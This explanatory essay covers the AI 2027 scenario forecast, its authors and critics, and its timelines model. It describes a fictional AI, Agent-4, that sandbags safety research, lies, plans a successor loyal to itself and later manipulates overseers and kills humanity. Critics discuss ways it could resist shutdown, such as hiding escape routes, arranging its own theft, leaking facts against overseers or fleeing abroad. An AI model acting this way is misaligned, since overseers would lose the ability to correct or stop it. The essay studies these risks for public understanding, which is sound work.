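# AI 2027: A Scenario Forecast as Public Communication

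## What is the AI Futures Project, and why did it write a story?

The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit that forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in Berkeley, California, in October 2024. On 3 April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and outperform people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. The story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call the story their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. That makes it a scenario forecast, a concrete story offered as a prediction. Planners more often write several alternative stories without committing to any of them.

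The AI Futures Project is a tax-exempt US charity that lists seven staff members. It gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. In September 2025, it reported a $1.44 million grant from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors.

AI 2027 has five authors. Kokotajlo writes on the AI Futures Project's blog that he left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk (both study the future of AI), and then at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard when AI 2027 was published. He had also researched how AI systems cope with deliberately misleading inputs. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and had worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean was finishing a combined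 bachelor's and master's degree in computer science at Harvard and specialised in forecasting AI chip production. Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

They came to the question with existing views. Kevin Roose noted in *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times article syndicated in The Star, that Kokotajlo and Lifland both had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have warned about AI for years. Kokotajlo had also told Roose that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity.

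### The ideas behind the story

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) quotes OpenAI's description, "generally smarter than humans", and Roose calls AGI a fuzzy term. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

Forecasts of when either will arrive are called timelines. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Two common ways to reduce that spread to one date are the mode, which is the most likely date, and the median, which is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If a forecaster thinks AGI will probably come soon but might take decades, the median falls later than the mode. AI 2027 takes its name from the authors' mode. Many readers took the year as a firmer prediction than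 that, so in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website explaining that their medians had been somewhat later.

Takeoff is the period in which AI that automates AI research leads to superintelligence. The argument is that AI that writes code well makes AI researchers faster, so better AI arrives sooner and speeds up the next round of research even more. At some point the AI systems would do the research themselves, and the pace would no longer depend on how fast people can think. People in the field call a fast takeoff an intelligence explosion. Timelines and takeoff are separate questions, since someone can expect AGI in 2045 and still think that superintelligence would follow within months.

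Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of goals other than those its developers intended. It can happen because nobody programs a modern AI's goals line by line. A company writes down how it wants the system to behave, trains it to behave that way, and tests the result. The tests show how the system behaves but not why. A system that passes every honesty test may have honesty as a goal in its own right, or may have learned to be honest only about the things its testers can check. AI 2027 points out that telling these apart would require reading the system's internal workings, and that the methods for doing so are not yet good enough.

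### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo had tried the form before. In August 2021, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, he wrote a long blog post, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), for a workshop on detailed future histories of AI. His method was to write a history of 2022, assume that it came true, write 2023 on top of it, and repeat. He meant to continue until the story reached some final outcome for humanity, but he stopped at 2026. In a later comment under the post, he said that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world, and that he had found this part difficult and confusing to write. So he already saw 2027 as the decisive year more than three years before the group published its forecast.

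The post appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, when language models did little more than continue text. Kokotajlo repeatedly asked what the obvious next step would be. Developers could tune a model that predicts text into one that holds a conversation. They could then let that chatbot write notes to itself while working toward an answer, which researchers now call chain of thought. Next, they could combine several models that call on one another and check one another's work. He called these "bureaucracies", and they closely resemble what the industry now calls agents. He also foresaw training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and American export controls on chips for China, though he expected the controls in 2024 and they came in 2022.

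His misses were large too, and Collier (2026) went through them with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected AI propaganda to become so effective that the internet would split into ideological territories, with American religious conservatives running their own email, payments and social network, but this didn't happen. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse. He also thought that useful agents would come from training on games, with the negotiation game Diplomacy as the breakthrough in 2025. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, but the agents of 2025 came from training on mathematics, coding and web research.

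In February 2025, Spicer (2025) published the only systematic grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, which marked 35 predictions from the sections for 2022 to 2024. His yearly tallies add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong, though his printed totals contain an addition error.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
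| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That is a good record for a story that its author expected to diverge quickly from the real world, but the measurement is rough. Spicer spent about an hour on it, went mostly by intuition, and changed several grades after showing them to Lifland, who by then worked with Kokotajlo. Other graders would score the predictions differently. Spicer counted the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive predictions, but Collier listed it as a miss a year later, and Kokotajlo did not object. Spicer also had the impression that the technical predictions had done better than those about society, which matters because the sequel has so much politics in it.

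Alexander, the post's loudest admirer, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing some exceptions. Kokotajlo is more modest. When Collier asked how much that record should increase her trust in AI 2027, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either". AI 2027 covers fewer years than the post, he said, but more technological upheavals, so it is probably harder to get right.

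### OpenAI, and the way out

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 as a governance researcher. Alexander mentions the hiring right after saying that others had also noticed the post, which implies but doesn't establish that the post got Kokotajlo the job. His work there was similar to the post. According to The Star, he wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to AGI might unfold. But his position limited how far he could speculate in public, according to Astral Codex Ten, so the promised sequel about 2027 never appeared.

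He resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret, or lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put about $2 million at risk, according to TIME. A year later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that friends had argued he could sign and criticise the company anyway, since OpenAI would never dare to enforce the clause. He said he had been much more afraid than he needed to be, mostly of breaking some law by accident. His own forecasts also influenced his decision, because an extra $2 million did not look very important if superintelligence was likely by the end of the decade. After a public outcry, in which OpenAI's own employees took his side, the company dropped the policy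 and he kept the shares.

After leaving, he could again speculate in public and say what he thought of his former employer. He still could not publish what he had seen inside the company, because he remained under confidentiality agreements, as TIME noted that September. The episode also gave him a reputation. Alexander told Patel that people in AI are hard to trust because so many of them profit from the hype, whereas this man had tried to give up millions in order to speak. Alexander found it hard to refuse him when the group asked for help.

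### Why a story

The AI Futures Project published some of its forecasts as an ordinary report would, with dates and probabilities, in research supplements to the scenario. It has given several reasons for leading with a story.

One reason for writing a story is that most talk about the future of AI is too vague to check. If an executive predicts AGI "within five years", nobody can tell in year two whether things are on course. When every chapter has a date, readers can see early on if the story is wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they wanted to risk being wrong in public, and to get others to do the same, so that people could see years later who had been right. This works only to the extent that the story makes measurable predictions. The 2021 post often didn't, and Kokotajlo conceded to Collier that his predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough to judge properly.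 AI 2027 has far more numbers, but the team describes it as one of many possible futures, which leaves room for argument over how much any single wrong prediction should count against them.

They also think that writing a full scenario teaches the writer something. In an abstract argument, a writer can jump from today's chatbots to superintelligence without saying what happens in between. A writer who moves forward a few months at a time has to decide who does what next, and sometimes finds that no answer is believable. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that the exercise made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". The writer may also find that a possibility that sounded crazy consists of steps that each make sense, or come across questions that nobody had asked. Kokotajlo told Collier that he only thought about how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings because his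 story had reached the year when millions of people would be asking about them.

Another reason for writing a story was communication. Kokotajlo thinks that people who argue about "fast" or "slow" takeoff often talk past each other, and that two people who each wrote down a story would find out sooner where they disagree. Alexander's reason is closer to persuasion. He told Patel that the heads of AI companies say AGI is a few years off, and people think that's crazy because the chatbots they know can do so little. The story was meant to supply the "transitional fossils", the steps between today's chatbots and AGI. In Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he hoped it would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get critics to be specific.

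Those aims are not fully compatible. A story can make an outcome feel plausible without making it more likely, and the authors insist on the website that AI 2027 is not an exhortation. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims. He regards it as a complement to conventional forecasting.

### How they wrote it

The group began in the summer of 2024 and used the method of the 2021 post. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it all again. They say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. They first arrived at the catastrophic ending, now the "race" branch, and added the "slowdown" branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. That second branch took several more attempts.

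Between drafts they tested the material in tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants act as companies, governments and AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues count about 25 games. AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives two other figures, more than a dozen and over 30, the larger of which probably includes later sessions. A game takes four hours and 8 to 14 players. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Play starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose that moment because it is the last one in the story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The games then went in very different directions and reached many more endings than the two in AI 2027. In some,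 the governments failed to notice what was happening and the leading company took charge. In others, China invaded Taiwan, and a few ended in world war.

More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. The AI Futures Project thanks Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists in the field, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI, among others. The company FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts for the research on timelines, takeoff and revenue.

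Alexander told Patel that the scenario was a "giant, giant spreadsheet" when he first saw it. The website credits him with rewriting the other authors' material in an engaging style. He claims less in Astral Codex Ten, where he describes himself as a part-time volunteer since October 2024 who did some of the writing and publicity, and disclaims credit for the forecast and most of the prose. He expected to be useful mainly for his fame, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor who sits beside an aid expert so that people will listen to the expert.

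Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, designed and built the website. They put a dashboard beside the text, with figures that change as the reader scrolls through the months. One figure is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half's worth of progress on its algorithms in one week.

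## What happens in AI 2027, and which political steps are disputed?

AI 2027 describes a fast takeoff inside a single company, whose AI takes over more and more of its research. Competition with China gives everyone in charge a reason to keep going. By the time researchers find evidence that the AI is working against them, it does most of the company's research. A committee has to vote on whether to keep using it, and the scenario's two endings start from that vote.

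Kokotajlo and colleagues are much more confident in the story up to the end of 2026 than in the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, the pace depends on AI itself, and they think that year's progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. Most of the disputed political steps come in this later part.

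### One company in front

In mid-2025 the first AI agents go on sale as personal assistants. They can order food or add up a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents do better and sometimes save programmers hours or days.

The leading developer is OpenBrain, an invented company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. By late 2025 it has spent $100 billion on datacentres, and it concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster, and later models speed up research far more. By the end of 2026, a cheaper version of Agent-1 is on sale, the stock market has risen 30%, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

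| System | First in use | Pace of progress on algorithms | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 times normal | OpenBrain, then the public from early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | OpenBrain, and China after a theft in February |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | OpenBrain; the public gets a smaller version in July |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | OpenBrain |

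In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms argues that no company will have a clear lead like OpenBrain's. He is a friendly critic who also expects humans to lose control of the Earth, most likely in 2028. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the piece, but Harms speaks only for himself. He thinks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together and will stay close, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish their results. He points out that OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it.

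Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that during an intelligence explosion a few months would turn into a big gap in ability. Their argument works if takeoff is as fast as they expect, which is a separate dispute. They don't explain in this reply what would keep the leader's secrets from leaking in the meantime, and their group, the AI Futures Project, argues elsewhere that secrets do leak. *Why America Wins*, its post about China, says that OpenAI and Anthropic constantly steal each other's algorithmic advances, and that this is why all the big companies are within about a year of each other.

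The ending depends heavily on how many companies share the lead. If one company is well ahead, a single committee's vote can slow down the most advanced AI research in the country, but if three companies are level, the same vote at one of them puts the other two in front.

### China's lag

The chapter "China Wakes Up" is set in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI because American export controls keep it from getting the best chips. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader has always distrusted software companies, but he now commits to AI. The government starts to merge the country's AI research into one effort under DeepCent and builds a huge datacentre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

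Harms doesn't think countries will suddenly recognise how important AI is, because most people and institutions change their minds gradually. He argues that even the release of ChatGPT only persuaded most of them that AI was "probably important". He expects China to be content with following closely, and doubts that its leaders feel they are falling behind. He would not be surprised if China were level or in the lead by August 2027, because it would have centralised its research while the West had not. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained also thinks the story underestimates China's chances. They wrote *Why America Wins* in reply because so many readers agreed with him.

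The reply is mostly about chips. AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expects those shares to hold through 2027. But the gap between the leading projects depends on how many chips each can use. Many companies share the American chips, so the leading one might have 15–20% of the world total, while China could put 10% into its national project. The American leader would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as DeepCent. This advantage is far smaller than the national totals suggest, which is why the scenario puts China only months behind.

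Other critics pointed to talent, since China graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as America. The group answers that, by its own takeoff forecast, a company with a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best alive, would progress only 25 times faster, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. By that measure, having two to four times as much talent would make little difference. The argument depends on that forecast, but it is consistent with one fact the post cites, that OpenAI spends six times as much on computing as on staff.

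The post concedes that if the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, with more energy and perhaps its own advanced chips. Since the authors' medians were later than 2027, this concession covers a good part of what they consider likely. The post also makes the American lead sound safer than it is in the story. It says that China lags by three to six months through 2028 and never fully catches up. In the story, the lag is down to two months by August 2027, and in the slowdown ending it has disappeared by December.

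Anthropic, which argues for strict export controls, explains differently how Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones. It credits their talent, loopholes in the controls, and what it calls large-scale, illicit distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation doesn't require spies, but it only works on models that outsiders can use, so it would stop helping China once American companies kept their best models to themselves, as OpenBrain does in 2027.

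### The theft of Agent-2

In the story, China relies on spies, who can probably steal a model only once because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They therefore wait for a good one. In February 2027 they take Agent-2, using an insider's credentials to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in 25 pieces from 25 servers. The theft takes less than two hours. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because China has cut its main datacentre off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

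Harms doubts that China would use so much of its spy network to steal one file. Stealing ideas for better algorithms takes fewer resources, and he expects anyone who wants a model like Agent-1 to be able to download an equivalent for free within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't address this point in their reply to him. The point may not need a reply, because Harms thinks the theft makes little difference to the plot. He writes that Washington would probably react in much the same way if American intelligence found out that China was nationalising its AI companies.

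### What Washington does

By early 2027 the government is better informed than the public, but it keeps reacting too late. In February AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Some officials suggest nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it. By August the White House has plans for seizing the datacentres of OpenBrain's American rivals, for bombing those in China, and for an emergency shutdown if an AI goes rogue. Diplomats sketch an arms-control treaty, but China's overtures about one lead nowhere.

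Harms finds this too orderly. The story never names the president, but Donald Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Harms calls him "wildly unpredictable". Harms doesn't believe that Trump would defer to his advisers or make AI his second priority by February 2027, though he thinks the Pentagon might. He expects governments to be mostly oblivious even that summer.

Kokotajlo and colleagues agree that the quality of the administration's policies varies wildly, but answer that it does sometimes listen to people who understand AI, since by spring 2025 it had turned against letting China buy Nvidia's H20 AI chip. One decision about chips is weak evidence for a year of competent crisis planning. The group's own tabletop exercises are also inconclusive, since in some of them the governments failed to notice what was happening.

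Harms also finds the story "unrealistically smooth" because no war breaks out, no terrorist attack distracts the president, and no important chief executive turns out to be a criminal. A reader named Yitzi wrote an alternative version in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The authors accept that this could happen, but explain that they left such events out because each is unlikely on its own and the story is made up of the most likely next steps. Suppose a crash, a war and mass unrest each have a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the story would leave out all three even though at least one would probably happen.

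### Secret models

OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. Its safety team has found that the model could hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection if it escaped and had a reason to. The company presents its decision as responsible, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. About 200 employees, 50 officials and China's spies know what Agent-2 can do.

OpenBrain also keeps Agent-3 inside the company. It runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can't contribute anything useful. OpenBrain waits until July, when competitors release models nearly as good as its own from January, to announce that it has built AGI and put a smaller version of Agent-3 on sale.

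Harms expects models like Agent-2 to reach the market by about May 2027. He argues that companies need releases to attract staff and investors, and that people in Silicon Valley love to talk about their successes. Another critic, Anton Leicht, thinks financial pressure will force companies to release their models, because continued progress requires growing investment, and investors and governments will want to see products that work.

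Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors paying for that long. They cite Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $30 billion that had never made a product. That shows investors will pay for a promise, but OpenBrain has already spent more than three times that much on datacentres by the end of 2025 and keeps building. A company with bills that size might have to show customers something sooner.

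The authors expect secrecy and also oppose it. AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* lists a post titled *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

### What the public notices

Americans in the story dislike AI from the start. In July 2027, 25% of them approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. Yet AI 2027 forecasts that only 4% will name AI as the country's main problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, even though AI can by then hack almost as well as the best human experts. Gallup (2026) does not offer a list of answers to this question, so people have to think of AI themselves.

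The host of AI Explained thinks this underestimates how unhappy people would be about AIs that can hack on their own. Kokotajlo and colleagues stand by the number because, they argue, the most frightening abilities would stay secret and the poll is hard to move even for things that worry a lot of people. Climate change, for example, had got 1% the month before. Their first reason depends on the companies' secrecy, so anyone who agrees with Harms that the models will be released should expect a higher figure.

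The 4% can only apply to the months before October 2027. In that month a whistleblower tells the New York Times about Agent-4, Congress issues subpoenas, and the share of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem jumps to 20%. Harms remarks that the vast majority still don't take it seriously. He also expects AI companies to be more popular than OpenBrain is in the scenario. AI 2027 notes that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 in 2025 and predicts that job losses will make it worse. Harms therefore expects less public anger than AI 2027 does, while the other critic expects more.

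Gallup's poll for February 2026 lends some support to both numbers. *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026) reports that 29% named the government as their top concern, 20% immigration, 11% the economy and 8% inflation. AI was not among the leading answers, which fits a low forecast for quiet times. But immigration had doubled from 10% in one month, so a dramatic leak could well produce a jump like the one in October 2027. AI becomes the top concern in the slowdown ending, though, and 20% would not have been enough for first place in this poll.

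### OpenBrain catches Agent-4

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's progress on algorithms every week. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, with a little training in honesty. The honesty training can only reward honest answers that someone can check. As a result, Agent-4 has not adopted the goals in OpenBrain's written specification. It pursues research success, knowledge and influence, and treats the rest as a nuisance, much as a chief executive might treat regulations.

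Agent-4 has no need to attack anyone because OpenBrain is about to have it design the next model, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

The older Agent-3 finds the first clue when it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and they get better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to do it badly. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover at odd moments. Any one of these results could be a false alarm. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 anyway, but DeepCent is two months behind, and the managers fear losing the lead. Then the memo leaks, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company.

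Wei Dai, who writes on the forum LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 would let any of this happen. It runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and knows how researchers look for misalignment, so it should expect the discovery. Yet in the slowdown ending it does not resist when the committee locks the memory its copies share.

Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Kokotajlo called Dai's objection a good one. He had thought of it before publication and kept the story as it was. Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but bad at office politics, and the committee might make its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it. Trying to escape would be very risky. If Agent-4 did talk its way out of trouble, the "race" ending would follow, so Dai's point may only make the "slowdown" ending less likely.

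Dai answered that waiting is also risky for Agent-4, and that it has subtler options, such as hiding a way out in the company's network, letting a competitor steal its weights, or leaking damaging facts about the people who want to shut it down. He also doubted that the committee could prepare a lockdown without the system that guards its computers finding out. Kokotajlo agreed that such moves were plausible but was not sure they were low-risk. He said players in the group's exercises had never tried them, perhaps for lack of imagination, and he thought Dai's objection was the best the group had received so far.

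Harms expects Agent-4 to have read AI 2027 and learned from it that a committee might shut it down. Agent-4 would then escape as a precaution, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might be happy to host it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are less sure of this part of the plot than the story makes them seem. In their notes, they list reasons why a misaligned AI might try to escape after all. They also think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, in which case there would be no vote.

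### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but not the problem. In November Agent-4 produces Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at company politics than any group of humans, and makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China is now three months behind and is itself alarmed about misalignment, so it offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. The president turns the offer down because America is winning. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could still have kept control.

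For two years, hardly anyone notices anything wrong. Agent-5 goes on general release in 2028, the economy booms, and people who lose their jobs are happy with the terms. People mock safety researchers because none of the disasters they predicted has happened. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own country's military that the other side is building terrible weapons. Both countries open special economic zones where AI directs the factories, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

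In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace. Both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a successor that the two AIs designed together. It is supposed to look after everyone, but it serves the two AIs. By mid-2030 people are in the way of its factories, and it uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone.

Harms finds this the only realistic ending of the two, though he would change some details. He thinks the AI might not need a special weapon and might breed the surviving humans into something like pets.

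### The slowdown ending

Here the committee votes 6–4 the other way, on the same evidence. OpenBrain locks the shared memory, so Agent-4's copies can no longer coordinate without people reading their messages. It brings in several dozen outside experts, who ask isolated copies the same questions and catch them telling contradictory lies. This gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read. This makes it slower, so it speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

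OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the delay. To make up for it, the president has the company absorb its five closest American competitors, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In January 2028 the researchers find a training method that gives the next model, Safer-2, the goals they intended. Safer-4, which arrives in April, is superintelligent.

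China has rushed AI development, and its AI is misaligned. In July 2028 that AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 makes the deal and reports it honestly to the White House. The public sees a peace treaty, which a new AI called Consensus-1 will enforce. The vice president wins the election, poverty disappears, and around 2030 an AI-assisted coup brings down the Chinese government. A world government under American control follows.

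The treaty is almost the same in both endings, down to the name of the AI that enforces it. The difference is that in the slowdown ending, one of the two AIs negotiating it has the goals that people tried to give it. The vote only gives people time to train such an AI. If the new training method had failed without anyone noticing, the slowdown ending could have been much like the race ending.

Harms says this ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He sees no reason why Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, since leaders used to managing people will tend to think better oversight is enough. He expects that if one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and that if both stopped, enthusiasts would take the models to a third country and carry on. He also thinks Trump would try for a third term, and that the fight over it could wreck any cooperation.

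Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending by asking how humans could most plausibly stay in control from the point where the two endings diverge. They don't claim that it is likely, and they say that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and needs luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They recommend neither ending, though they think the committee is right to slow down. Even in this ending, ten to twenty executives and officials control a superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that this group would eventually hand its power back to elected institutions, and also plausible that it would keep that power for good.

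## How did the authors arrive at 2027, and was the model sound?

The 2027 date came before the model. It was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the project began in 2024, and he had reached it mostly by intuition. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that Kokotajlo saw AI systems as already good at nearly everything except long tasks with many steps. He thought a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might fix that. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI systems seemed likely to still be below the ceiling after 2027.

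The group made its quantitative forecast of the date late in the project. By then Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the group kept 2027. Lifland describes the forecast as mainly an explanation of the group's reasoning. A flaw in the model therefore doesn't refute 2027 on its own, but the model also gives the year less independent support than a reader might expect from a research supplement full of simulations.

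Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of them. The AI doesn't have to be good at choosing which experiments to run. In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A separate forecast covers how quickly superintelligence would follow.

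### How long a task can an AI do?

The forecast rests on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, where Nikola Jurkovic was a part-time intern. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI. AI systems succeed at nearly all tasks that take a person less than a minute, and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates to find the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a fifth as long.

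A horizon of one hour refers to tasks that take a human an hour, however long the AI takes. In March 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, although the faster figure is based on only a few models.

The measure is useful because it puts very different AI systems on one scale, but it depends on who the humans are and what the tasks are. METR's testers were competent but often new to the code they worked on. On some problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a 2026 example of how the choice of tasks matters. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the horizon may be hours or days at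 90% success, but months by a less demanding standard. By the time Filan, then at METR, recorded his conversation with Lifland, METR's latest 50% figure was about 14 hours, and its tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models.

### Extending the trend

The simpler of the two methods asks how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and then when the trend will get there. Lifland and Jurkovic chose these inputs, with 80% confidence intervals in brackets:

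| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon needed | 10 years [1 month to 1,200 years] | 1.5 months [16 hours to 2 years] |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months [2.5 to 9] | Same |
| Chance that doublings get faster / stay steady / get slower | 45% / 45% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months [0.5 to 30] | Same |
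| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months [0.25 to 6] | Same |

The two forecasters differ by a factor of about 80 on the horizon needed. Lifland thinks a six-month horizon on real work would be enough to automate large coding projects. He raises the figure to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers are slower than the best engineers. Jurkovic thinks an AI with a one-month horizon on METR's existing scale could already automate much of AI research with a little human help.

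The doubling time of 4.5 months is a compromise between METR's long-term trend of 7 months, its recent trend of 3.5 months, and a trend of 2.5 months on another coding benchmark. The forecasters weighed the greater robustness of the longer trends against the recency of the others.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes about 16.3 doublings. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, that takes 73 months, which leads to April 2031. Jurkovic's threshold is only about ten doublings away, or 45 months, which leads to December 2028. The small adjustments at the bottom of the table add about three months to each date.

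Neither date is in 2027, but two more assumptions make the forecast earlier: each doubling may take less time than the last, and AI will speed up its own development along the way. The progress multiplier starts at about 1.1 and, by the time the superhuman coder arrives, reaches 8.5 in Lifland's version and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. It applies to algorithms, which they treat as half of AI progress, with computing power as the other half.

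A computer program then draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times to produce the forecast, which is the spread of those dates.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In the runs where progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65. The total time for infinitely many doublings is a geometric series. If the first takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* less time, then

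*d* + *d*(1 − *r*) + *d*(1 − *r*)² + … = *d*/*r*

With *d* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.1, the answer is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around December 2028, without counting any speed-up from AI research assistants. This growth is superexponential, meaning faster than exponential, though many other curves are too.

The number of doublings needed now matters much less. After *n* doublings, the time that has passed is (*d*/*r*)(1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ), which gives these results, again before any speed-up:

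| Time saved at each doubling | Months to an infinite horizon | Months to Lifland's threshold | Months to Jurkovic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 73 | 45 |
| 5% | 90 | 51 | 36 |
| 10% | 45 | 37 | 29 |
| 15% | 30 | 28 | 24 |

The disagreement between the two forecasters shifts the predicted date by 28 months if doublings are steady, but by only eight if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In the accelerating case, the starting point matters just as little. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings behind one with a horizon of 15 minutes. With steady doublings, it would reach Lifland's threshold more than 13 years later. With accelerating doublings, it would get there only eight months later, because any number of doublings fits within the same 45 months.

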